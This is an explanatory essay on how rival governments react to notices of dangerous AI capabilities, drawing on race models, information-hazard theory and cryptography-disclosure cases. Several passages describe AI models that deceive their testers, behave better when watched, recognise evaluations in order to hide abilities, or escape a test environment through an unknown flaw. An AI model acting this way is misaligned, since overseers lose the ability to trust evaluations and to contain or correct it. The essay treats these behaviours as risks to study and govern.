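# Warnings of shared danger and warnings of strategic advantage: how rival states respond to news of dangerous AI capabilities

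## What a capability warning between rival states is

A capability warning is a message from one government to another that an AI system can now do something dangerous. States already notify each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, neither of which any state wants. A warning about AI is different because the receiver may want the capability it describes.

In a hypothetical case, two governments are rivals in AI, and one sends the other two notices in the same month. In the first, it reports that a model under test at one of its companies deceived its testers. The model gave false accounts of its own work and behaved better when it judged that people were watching. In the second, the government reports that a different model, working alone, can break into well-defended computer networks. Neither notice includes code or explains how the model was trained.

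The receiver learns from the first notice that systems of this general kind can deceive the people who build them. If its own companies are training something similar, they may have the same problem without knowing it, and going faster would leave them less time to find out. The receiver learns from the second notice that someone else has a tool that might be aimed at its ministries and power grid. The tool would still exist if the receiver halted all its own AI work. If it built an equivalent, it could find the holes in its own networks first and threaten to respond in kind. So a receiver might fully believe both notices, yet slow down because of the first and speed up because of the second.

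### Basic terms

A *capability crossing* is the point at which tests or events show that an AI system can do something that people had already defined as dangerous. Without a prior definition, two governments can argue indefinitely about whether a crossing has occurred. The *sender* is the state or developer that gives the warning, and the *receiver* is the rival that gets it. *Pursuit* is the receiver's decision to speed up its own development because of a warning. A *notification regime* is a set of agreed rules on what states must or may report to one another, to whom, when and in what detail.

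Anyone drafting such rules has to decide early whether they cover events or abilities. An *incident notice* reports that something harmful has happened, while a *capability notice* reports that a system can do something, whether or not it ever has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction for the information companies share. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formal notification to an authority after a specific event, usually under a legal duty. It treats news of "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons, as part of a voluntary, continuing exchange. The Forum also prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and early signs, because it fears that very broad mandatory reporting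 rules would discourage companies from volunteering them.

The first invented notice fits this scheme badly. The model did deceive people, but nobody outside the laboratory was harmed, so the Forum would probably treat the event as a precursor, not an incident. It is also unclear whether the notice would belong in the channel for "AI-related incidents" that Beijing and Washington agreed to set up in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The second notice is purely a capability notice.

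### How the news travels, and who can stop it

The company that built a model is usually the first to discover that it has crossed a capability threshold. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes three sources of test results: the developer's own evaluations, outside researchers to whom the developer gives access, and independent auditors. According to the paper, nothing can substitute for the developer's own evaluations, because staff know the design and have deeper access to the model than outsiders do. Without a legal duty to test and report, the developer therefore controls nearly everything at this stage. It can decline to run a test, refuse access to outsiders, or run the test and keep the results to itself.

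A test may also fail to detect a dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model able to recognise a test could deliberately behave well during it. The developer of such a model may then have no news to suppress. This possibility matters much more for the first invented notice than for the second.

The news goes next from the developer to its government. A real case in 2026 followed most of this path. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

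*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the conversations back to the summer and reports that they stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping service, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The government also asked the companies to pause this work. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites people who told Reuters that all three did. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

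A government at this step can thus withhold a report and also stop the research that would produce the next one. According to the same sources, the NSA is considering requiring a first look at any significant code-breaking result, though Reuters could not establish whether this would be a formal rule or who would enforce it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed content with the arrangement. He said on a podcast that it was the government's place to decide "who sees what when".

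The warning then goes abroad, in this case to an ally first. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). An ally that learns something this way is not free to pass it on. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify them, and he referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

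On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies publicly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei's account includes no private notice to Beijing. China appears in it only because intelligence officials feared that it could steal the work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. If the Chinese government had no other source, it learned of the crossing from the agencies' press release.

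Governments faced this kind of choice before AI. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw so it can be fixed or keep it secret for intelligence use. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that the process was meant to weigh secrecy against safety but favors one side. He also complained that the experts who could have explained the December announcement were staying quiet.

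Finally, the news may get no further than the receiving government. Officials may not believe the notice, or they may classify it and never show it to the companies whose models have the problem. Classifying the second invented notice might not matter much, since the people who defend networks and the people who read intelligence reports often work in the same building. Classifying the first could defeat its purpose, because only developers can check their own models for deception.

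### One question for sorting warnings

The difference between the two invented notices is whether the receiver would be in more or less danger if it built the same thing.

A warning is *hazard-revealing* if its main news is a danger that grows when the receiver builds similar systems or speeds up work on them. Examples include AI systems deceiving their developers and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A warning is *advantage-revealing* if its main news is that the sender has an ability the receiver would benefit from having. The danger then comes from lacking that ability, so it shrinks if the receiver builds similar systems.

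A *mixed warning* contains significant news of both shared danger and strategic advantage. For example, if a model escaped its test environment by exploiting a software flaw that no human knew about, any other developer would have reason to be careful because the model's developers could not contain it. Any intelligence service would also have reason to want such a model because it can find unknown flaws. *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, combines danger and advantage in the same way on a larger scale.

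The question concerns danger to the receiver, not to the world. The world may well be more dangerous when two states have network-breaking models than when only one does, and the receiver may know this and still build its own. It is also the receiver's answer that counts. A sender may be certain that it is warning about loss of control, while officials in the receiving state read the warning as proof of how strong the sender's models have become.

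The division between warnings of shared danger and warnings of strategic advantage also differs from the division between incidents and capabilities. If a model breaks into a real hospital network, a rival state can learn about that ability from the incident notice about as well as from a test score.

"Hazard-revealing" and "advantage-revealing" are not settled terms in the literature. The closest earlier distinction is probably from Shevlane and colleagues, who separated tests of whether a model can do extreme harm (dangerous capability evaluations) from tests of whether it is inclined to (alignment evaluations). The two distinctions don't quite match. Shevlane and colleagues list skill at deceiving humans as one of nine dangerous capabilities, along with cyber-offence and AI development, whereas by the one-question test a model that deceives its own developers is a hazard to whoever builds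 it.

Shevlane and colleagues came closer in a passage about competition between companies. Results on dangerous capabilities tend to reflect how capable a model is overall, so a competitor that sees them may conclude that it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. They suggested that developers could report alignment problems to each other promptly, with only a rough description of the training. Developers would report dangerous capabilities when a model passed certain thresholds, which could be high, and withhold further details until deployment. They offered this as an illustration for companies, not states, and did not test it.

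*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses warnings that carry both kinds of news, which makes them mixed warnings by the one-question test. In Ding's model of two competing laboratories, a warning proves that a dangerous capability exists, which raises the harm the rival expects from rushing. It also suggests that the sender has made progress, which raises the value of catching up as long as the sender has a *contestable lead*, one the rival could still close by speeding up. Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding calls the dangerous finding itself the "hazard", a broader use of the word than the one here.

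### Information hazards

The underlying worry is older than these systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a name in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false alarms because the information must be true.

Bostrom then divided the idea into types, several of which closely fit capability warnings. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can arise without them, as when merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. The second invented notice is an idea hazard, and so, arguably, was the cryptography announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with the data hazard by withholding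 their methods and even the exact dates of their discoveries, but they still revealed that a model can find such weaknesses.

Two more of Bostrom's categories concern what a rival can learn indirectly. An *attention hazard* arises because an adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and a warning about one of them narrows the search, even if the idea was already public. A *signaling hazard* arises when the act of communicating reveals something about the communicator. Even the first invented notice carries some signaling hazard, because a model that can fool a team of professional testers is presumably very capable.

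Silence can be risky too. Bostrom observed that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. A public announcement of weaknesses in unnamed algorithms, found by undisclosed methods, is fairly close to that situation.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly set aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. On its own, the concept of an information hazard therefore only gives reasons to share less. But withholding the first invented notice could also cause harm, because a receiver that never hears about the deceptive model may go on to build one like it.

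### One rule or two

A notification regime could have a single rule, under which a state reports every crossing above some level of severity, in the same form and to the same office. This is simple, and no official has to classify a discovery in a hurry or trust a rival's classification. It could instead have two rules, so that hazard-revealing warnings go out quickly and in full, while advantage-revealing ones go later, with less detail, to fewer people, or not at all. The case for two rules depends on whether receivers respond differently to the two kinds of news, whether a sender can tell which kind it has before it must decide, and whether there is a workable way to handle mixed warnings, which may be most of them.

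## How a warning changes a rival's choice to speed up or slow down

A rival that receives a warning has to decide whether speeding up is still worth it. Ding models this decision as a subtraction. The model has two laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A has run a safety test and knows how far its research has advanced and whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Laboratory B knows neither of these things and sees only whether A issues a warning. It then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run or moving engineers and computing power onto an immediate push.

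Ding limits the warning to proof that the danger exists. The warning includes no test scores or technical instructions, so B has to infer what it can about A's progress from the warning alone. B can do this because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

### The payoff from speeding up

Once B knows that the danger is real, its gain from accelerating, compared with keeping to its schedule, is

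v − c − h

The first term, v, is the value of catching up, such as a better chance of winning a contested market. It is high (v_H) if A has reached an advanced milestone and low (v_L) if A has not. This order holds only while B can still contest A's lead. If the lead were beyond reach, the order would reverse and news of A's progress would discourage B. The second term, c, is the cost of accelerating, including the ordinary risk of rushing. The third, h, is the extra risk once B knows the hazard is real.

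Ding calculates h from an accident that would hurt both laboratories. In the paper's example, B would lose 100 units in the accident. Rushing raises the accident's probability by one percentage point if there is no special hazard and by four points if there is. The hazard therefore adds three points, so h = 100 × 0.03 = 3. The ordinary one-point risk is counted in c, adding 1 to a direct cost of 2, so c is also 3.

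B does not know whether v is high or low. If it thinks A has advanced with probability m, its expected gain from accelerating is

m × v_H + (1 − m) × v_L − c − h

Setting this to zero and solving for m gives the belief at which B is indifferent, which Ding calls u:

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

B speeds up if its confidence that A has advanced is above the threshold u, and keeps to its schedule if it is below. Ding sets the value of catching up at 10 if A has advanced (v_H) and 0 if it has not (v_L). Speeding up reduces B's return by 6, so the threshold is 6/10, or 60%. If B is 70% sure that A has advanced, it expects 7 from catching up and a net return of +1, so it speeds up. If B is only 30% sure, it expects 3 and a net return of −3, so it keeps to its schedule. B accepts the danger as proved in both cases.

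In the same example, before the warning, B thought there was a 20% chance that A had found a dangerous capability and, allowing for that, a 22% chance that A was advanced. B's return from accelerating was 2.2 − 3 − 0.6 = −1.4, so it had no reason to hurry. The warning raised B's belief that A was advanced from 22% to 70%, which added 4.8 to the return. It also raised the chance of facing h from 20% to 100%, which subtracted 2.4. The news of danger did discourage B from accelerating, but only half as much as the news of progress encouraged it.

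Without the news of progress, B's belief would stay at 22%, confirming the hazard would lower its return to −3.8, and B would not pursue the capability. Ding proves more generally that a warning would never cause pursuit if dangerous findings were no more common in advanced projects than in others. The 70% figure is also a kind of upper limit, because it assumes A had to publish every positive finding. B discounts a voluntary warning because advanced laboratories have more reason to stay silent.

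### Dangers that raise h

Ding uses a single h and assumes it is positive. Ding does not examine whether h differs between kinds of danger, so what follows extends the model beyond what Ding proved.

A warning about loss of control is hazard-revealing, so it should raise h. If h rises from 3 to 6, a receiver that is 70% sure of the sender's progress would get a return of −2 from rushing, so it keeps to its schedule. The threshold for rushing rises to 90%. In terms of Ding's accident, this is equivalent to rushing adding seven percentage points to the risk instead of four. The decision flips at h = 4, so in this example a fairly small increase in perceived danger is enough to change it.

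A model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the direction of this effect. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in nearly every field) or races towards it, and the model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning safely, since a collapse of civilisation would outweigh any strategic gain. When the harm is large enough relative to that benefit, each state does better by pausing, even if it cares only about itself. Roussel and colleagues also point out that states act on how large they perceive the harm to be, and a warning could change that perception.

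In the model, when the perceived cost h is lower, the leading state may prefer to pause while the trailing state races, because the trailing state sees a small chance of overtaking a careful leader. A warning could then raise h for both governments but slow only the one that sent it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result for a different reason. They study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster that would ruin both firms becomes more likely as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when this hazard is low, and only a pattern of restraint is stable when it is high. Even then, a firm that is strictly behind keeps racing, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system and the firm's speed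 adds no danger until it catches up.

Whether a warning slows a receiver down depends partly on where the receiver thinks the danger comes from. If accidents come from rushed work, the danger is high for anyone who rushes, including a laggard. If they come from the capability of the leading system, a government two years behind could fully believe a loss-of-control warning and still see no reason to slow down yet. A notice about a model that deceived its testers would probably have more effect on such a government if it included how capable the model was, since the receiver could then judge how soon it would face the same problem. That detail would also help the receiver judge how far ahead the sender is.

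Ding also assumes that B can verify the danger, which rival governments often cannot do. Suppose h is 6 and the receiver is 70% sure that the sender has advanced, but thinks there is only an even chance that the danger is real, so it counts half of h. The return is 7 − 3 − 3 = +1, and the receiver speeds up, although it would have held back if fully convinced of the danger. A doubtful receiver may also doubt the sender's progress, but people can dismiss the alarm and still notice the achievement. Sam Altman called Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", which Ding cites as a sign of how a competitor might read a safety warning.

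### Abilities that make h negative

h might change sign if the warning is about cyber attack. A receiver with the same ability could find and fix the holes in its own networks, so confirming the danger makes speeding up safer for it, at least in this respect. Suppose this defensive benefit outweighs the added accident risk and h is −2. The return is then 7 − 3 + 2 = +6 for a receiver that is 70% sure of the sender's progress, and +2 for one that is 30% sure.

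| Extra risk once the danger is confirmed (h) | Belief needed to speed up (u) | Return at 30% belief | Return at 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in Ding's example | 60% | −3 | +1 |
| 6, a graver danger to whoever builds the system | 90% | −6 | −2 |
| −2, an ability that helps its owner defend itself | 10% | +2 | +6 |

Ding's finding that a warning without news of progress never causes pursuit depends on h being positive. With h at −2, a receiver that still gives the sender a 22% chance of being advanced has a return of +1.2, so it speeds up. If h fell below −3, the threshold would be negative, and the receiver would speed up whatever it believed about the sender. A government could not keep a warning about cyber capabilities from provoking a rival by hiding how advanced its own laboratories were.

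But h may not be negative for cyber capabilities, because there is some evidence that the ability helps its holder defend itself. A British government trial used AI to search for security flaws and found more than 1,300 across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Any state that can run such a search on its own systems has a reason to want the tool.

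A receiver that wants the tool may not need to build it, however. It could buy access to someone else's model, ask an ally to run the search, or install patches that others produce. If those would do, the receiver can get the defensive benefit without speeding up, and h is positive again. Ding adds that a purely defensive expansion of access does not carry the hazard cost h, and that researchers measuring pursuit should not count it as an acceleration. But defensive expansion and acceleration are hard to tell apart. In April 2026, for example, shortly after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme of trusted access to its cyber tools that had been running since February. Ding concludes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

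Buying access to foreign AI models works only as long as the supplier keeps selling. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fears about this access sped up the South Korean government's push to control the systems that defend critical infrastructure. South Korea is an American ally. A rival has much less reason to expect American companies to keep selling it their best defensive models, so it is more likely to see building its own as the only reliable defence.

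The sign of h can therefore differ between receivers of the same warning. It can also differ between abilities, since h is a balance between the danger of building something and the protection it gives. A model that can break into networks might escape or be stolen, and a receiver that took those risks seriously enough would belong in the upper rows of the table instead.

### The attention hazard

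The cases so far involve a receiver that is already considering the project and deciding whether to speed up. Sometimes, though, the receiver has never seriously considered the project or has judged it hopeless. Bostrom's attention hazard applies to both cases. Ding's model doesn't include this effect, because B knows from the start what it would be pursuing.

The effect is most naturally treated as a change in v. Suppose an ability would be worth 10 to a receiver, but the receiver thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone can build it. The expected value of trying is 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3, so the receiver doesn't start the project, even if nobody is worried about accidents. If a warning then establishes that someone has built it, the expected value rises towards 10, even though the sender has revealed no technical details. Similarly, in the two-state model of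 Roussel and colleagues, confidence that superintelligence is achievable encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational over a wider range of conditions.

In the usual example of an attention hazard, the sender of the warning was expressing worry, not showing off an ability. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda, wrote to the head of its military committee, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda "only became aware of them" because its enemy kept saying in public how worried it was that anyone could make them from ordinary materials. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. It came from one of two computers that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they had been stolen from Atif's office.

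Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have been a television appearance in November 1997 by the US defence secretary, William Cohen. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. According to the former CIA director George Tenet, however, al-Qaeda's interest began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Zawahiri's "only" is hard to take literally, because the world's press covered that attack widely. Still, he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the explanation.

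The programme was rather feeble. It started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its microbiologist could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and al-Qaeda abandoned its Kandahar laboratory after the American-led intervention in late 2001. If the American warnings did prompt the programme, al-Qaeda took a goal from them but still lacked the means to reach it.

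A rival state has the means to act on what it learns, and there is at least one claimed case of a state doing so. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan learned that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and that this inspired Japan to develop and use its own in the Second World War. The paper gives the case one sentence and cites another scholar for it, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is striking because the message was a promise not to use the weapons.

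The same paper also gives a reason to think the attention hazard is smaller between major powers. Sophisticated adversaries probably already know the easily discovered ideas or will soon find them, and unsophisticated ones learn the most from publicity. Every government with a serious AI programme knows that AI can help people break into computers, so a warning that said only this would not draw its attention to anything new.

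An organisation can know about a goal for years without thinking it worth funding yet. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions chosen in 2000. Partly because of the rumours and partly because a new internal model was doing unusually well, OpenAI set its AI agents to work on all the prize problems still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

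OpenAI's researchers already knew of the problem before they heard the rumour, which was partly wrong. It concerned work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have a result on a related set of equations. OpenAI's researchers had seen none of that work. This was a contest over mathematics, with no safety warning or feared accident, but it shows that a hint that something is now feasible can be enough to prompt an immediate effort by a receiver with a strong enough model, even when the hint is inaccurate.

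### From laboratories to governments

Ding's numbers illustrate the equation and aren't estimates for real laboratories, and the table's values of 6 and −2 for h are also invented. The signs of the effects therefore matter more than their sizes. The model describes two companies, and the rival makes a single yes-or-no choice.

Some of the model's assumptions are easy to relax. In an appendix, Ding lets the competitor's cost of accelerating vary, so that A no longer knows it exactly. Pursuit then becomes steadily more likely as the belief in A's progress rises, rather than starting at a sharp threshold. A public warning also has many readers, and a government may speed up because it expects a third government to do so. A model with one rival cannot capture this effect.

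Treating the decision as a single choice is a bigger simplification. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause now and resume later if its competitor moves ahead, which makes pausing less risky. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and restraint are both stable, so two governments could receive the same warning, agree about v, c and h, and still either race or hold back, depending on what each expected the other to do.

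Governments also have options that Ding's laboratory B lacks. A government that receives a warning can bargain, by offering to slow down if the sender does the same or by asking for proof before it acts. It can also spy on the sender. Stealing the sender's work could be much cheaper than repeating it, and a warning about an unreleased model helps an intelligence service decide where to look. Finally, it can threaten the sender. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposed deterrence regime called MAIM, in which states would derail a rival's attempt to build superintelligence through covert sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack. A receiver might find such an attack more tempting if it thought the sender's lead was too large to close by speeding up. In Ding's equation, that receiver would look the same as a laboratory that had stayed on schedule.

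The result also depends on who in the government does the calculation. The armed forces and intelligence services would gain most of v, while the people best placed to judge h are probably safety researchers at the companies and whatever regulator oversees them. If officials classify a loss-of-control notice so that only the armed forces and intelligence services assess it, they may leave h out of the calculation. Without h, the return at a 70% belief in the sender's progress would be +4.

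## What a warning tells a rival about who is ahead

In Ding's model, news that the sender has advanced encourages a rival to speed up, provided the lead is contestable. Other models of technology races cover relative position in more detail, and in several of them the same news can lead a rival to slow down. In the two models of safety below, everyone already knows that the technology is dangerous, so a warning could only add information about who is ahead and by how much.

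### When safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

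A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds the rival winning. If e is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. That would give it a 60% chance of success, worth 0.6, while staying behind would be worth only half of 0.8, or 0.4. So the leader has to cut its safety too. Once the leader is down to 0.4, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, and staying behind is also worth 0.2. The laggard no longer gains by undercutting, so the leader can stop there. In general, up to a maximum of 1,

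leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

A lead of 0.2 therefore means a 60% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 means 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with a private case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information case, in which teams don't know even their own. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. When information is private, only weak teams cut safety, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When it is public, two strong teams will also cut safety if their capabilities are close. They call this an information hazard and conclude that "we'd be better off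 not knowing".

But private information can also be riskier than public information. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. The only ranking that holds throughout the model is that complete ignorance is safest.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team may not know its own capability, because AI organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. A government that knows roughly how much computing power a rival has could learn something about what its own computers could do from a warning that the rival's model has crossed a threshold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that could raise the risk even if the government learned nothing about the gap between the two.

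### Decisive races

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the model to two states racing for a powerful military technology. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance, the enmity and the shared disaster. Each state's capability is fixed in advance, and both states choose their safety levels once. The main change is that the better performer can now lose. If one state's performance (capability minus safety) exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

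1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. Decisiveness is low when success depends on luck or on searching through untested ideas, and high when the route is clear, as it often is for a new version of an existing technology. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case in which m is infinite and the better performer always wins.

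In this model, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, because the laggard gains little by cutting safety and the leader has no need to. If they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

Which effect is larger depends on m. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As m falls and the race becomes less decisive, evenly matched states that know they are level quickly go back to investing in safety, because cutting it no longer gains them much. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states trying to make up for their weakness, and they respond less to changes in m.

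Armstrong and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this is true only if the race is also decisive. The other half of the earlier result still holds: ignorance of one's own capability is at least as safe as private knowledge of it. Even in a decisive race, secrecy may not help much. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% for this example, whether information is private or public.

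Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that m is fixed and that both states know it, but a warning could change m. In their account of the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and scientists were still publishing major results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as the race becoming more decisive. A capability warning could have a similar effect by showing that a line of research works, which could make it more dangerous for close rivals to know that they are close.

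They also offer historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The satellite Sputnik, also launched in October 1957, proved publicly that the Soviet Union had a real but small lead. The United States gave new priority to its delayed satellite project and put its first satellite in orbit four months later.

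These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories and did not measure decisiveness. Missile counts are also weak evidence of how safely anyone built the missiles. The researchers suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly sharing its capabilities. That may be right, but the Soviet Union would have had to admit that it was behind, which its boasting was meant to hide.

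### Leads that discourage a rival

A rival that learns it is behind might also put less effort into the race. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely but costs more, and the loser gets nothing. The model doesn't include accidents, so it addresses how fast the firms work but not how safely.

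When firms can see each other's progress, one firm's first breakthrough leads a rival that has not yet had one to reduce its effort, and a rival that has to increase it. The size of the effect depends on the prize, the cost of effort and how heavily firms discount the future. With the prize and the cost parameter both set at 1 and almost no discounting, Kocourek's equations show a firm without a breakthrough reducing its effort from about 0.36 to 0.25 after its rival has one. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort from 0.38 to 0.67 when its rival has one too.

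Kocourek then assumes that progress is secret but that firms can prove they have made a breakthrough without giving away the technology. Such proof resembles a capability warning that withholds the methods. A firm reveals its breakthrough immediately only if the research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, the firm never reveals its breakthrough, because the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder if it knew. If the difficulty is in between, a successful firm may wait for its rival to reveal first.

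An older paper, Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004), showed that a leading innovator may publish interim results even though they help its rival, because publishing signals commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to leave. Ding cites two more recent papers. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) study when revealed progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that something is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. In their model, firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect.

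How a discouraged state reacts could depend on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger performance gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A warning that reveals a large lead might therefore make a mildly hostile rival more cautious but a very hostile one less so.

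News of an uncatchable lead is also more likely to stop a rival when coming second is worth little. This is true of a patent race by definition, but usually not of a contest over cyber tools. A state that takes two years longer than the leader to build a model that can break into networks still gets the defensive benefit, so it may give up hope of being first and carry on anyway.

Nobody has tested these predictions on states racing to build AI, but economists can study similar questions in the drug industry, which has detailed records of research projects. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) uses data on individual clinical trials to examine how firms respond when competitors disclose interim success. Zhang hypothesized that the news could deter or encourage a firm, depending on the competitors' strength in the race. An equivalent study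 of governments would need dated records of secret training runs and of what officials believed about their rivals at the time.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Besides how advanced the sender's AI is, a rival might want to know whether the sender is still developing it.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and study two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Only further development adds to the danger, so a firm that stops can keep profiting from what it has built. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other does too.

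If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow if it stops. If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, it keeps racing in the meantime, so stopping alone achieves little. When the delay is long enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. When the delay is short, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. If firms also doubt whether their rival would ever stop, an early stop can become harder to sustain as monitoring improves, before it becomes easier.

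In their companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a company's internal models stay hidden until deployment. The longer a model stays hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the restraint more tempting. Early notice of unreleased capabilities could shorten that delay.

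Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result for teams that choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. When rivals can respond, information also lets each side make its restraint conditional on the other's. Ding lists a paper by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) among recent work on how gaps in what rivals can observe affect risk-taking and restraint.

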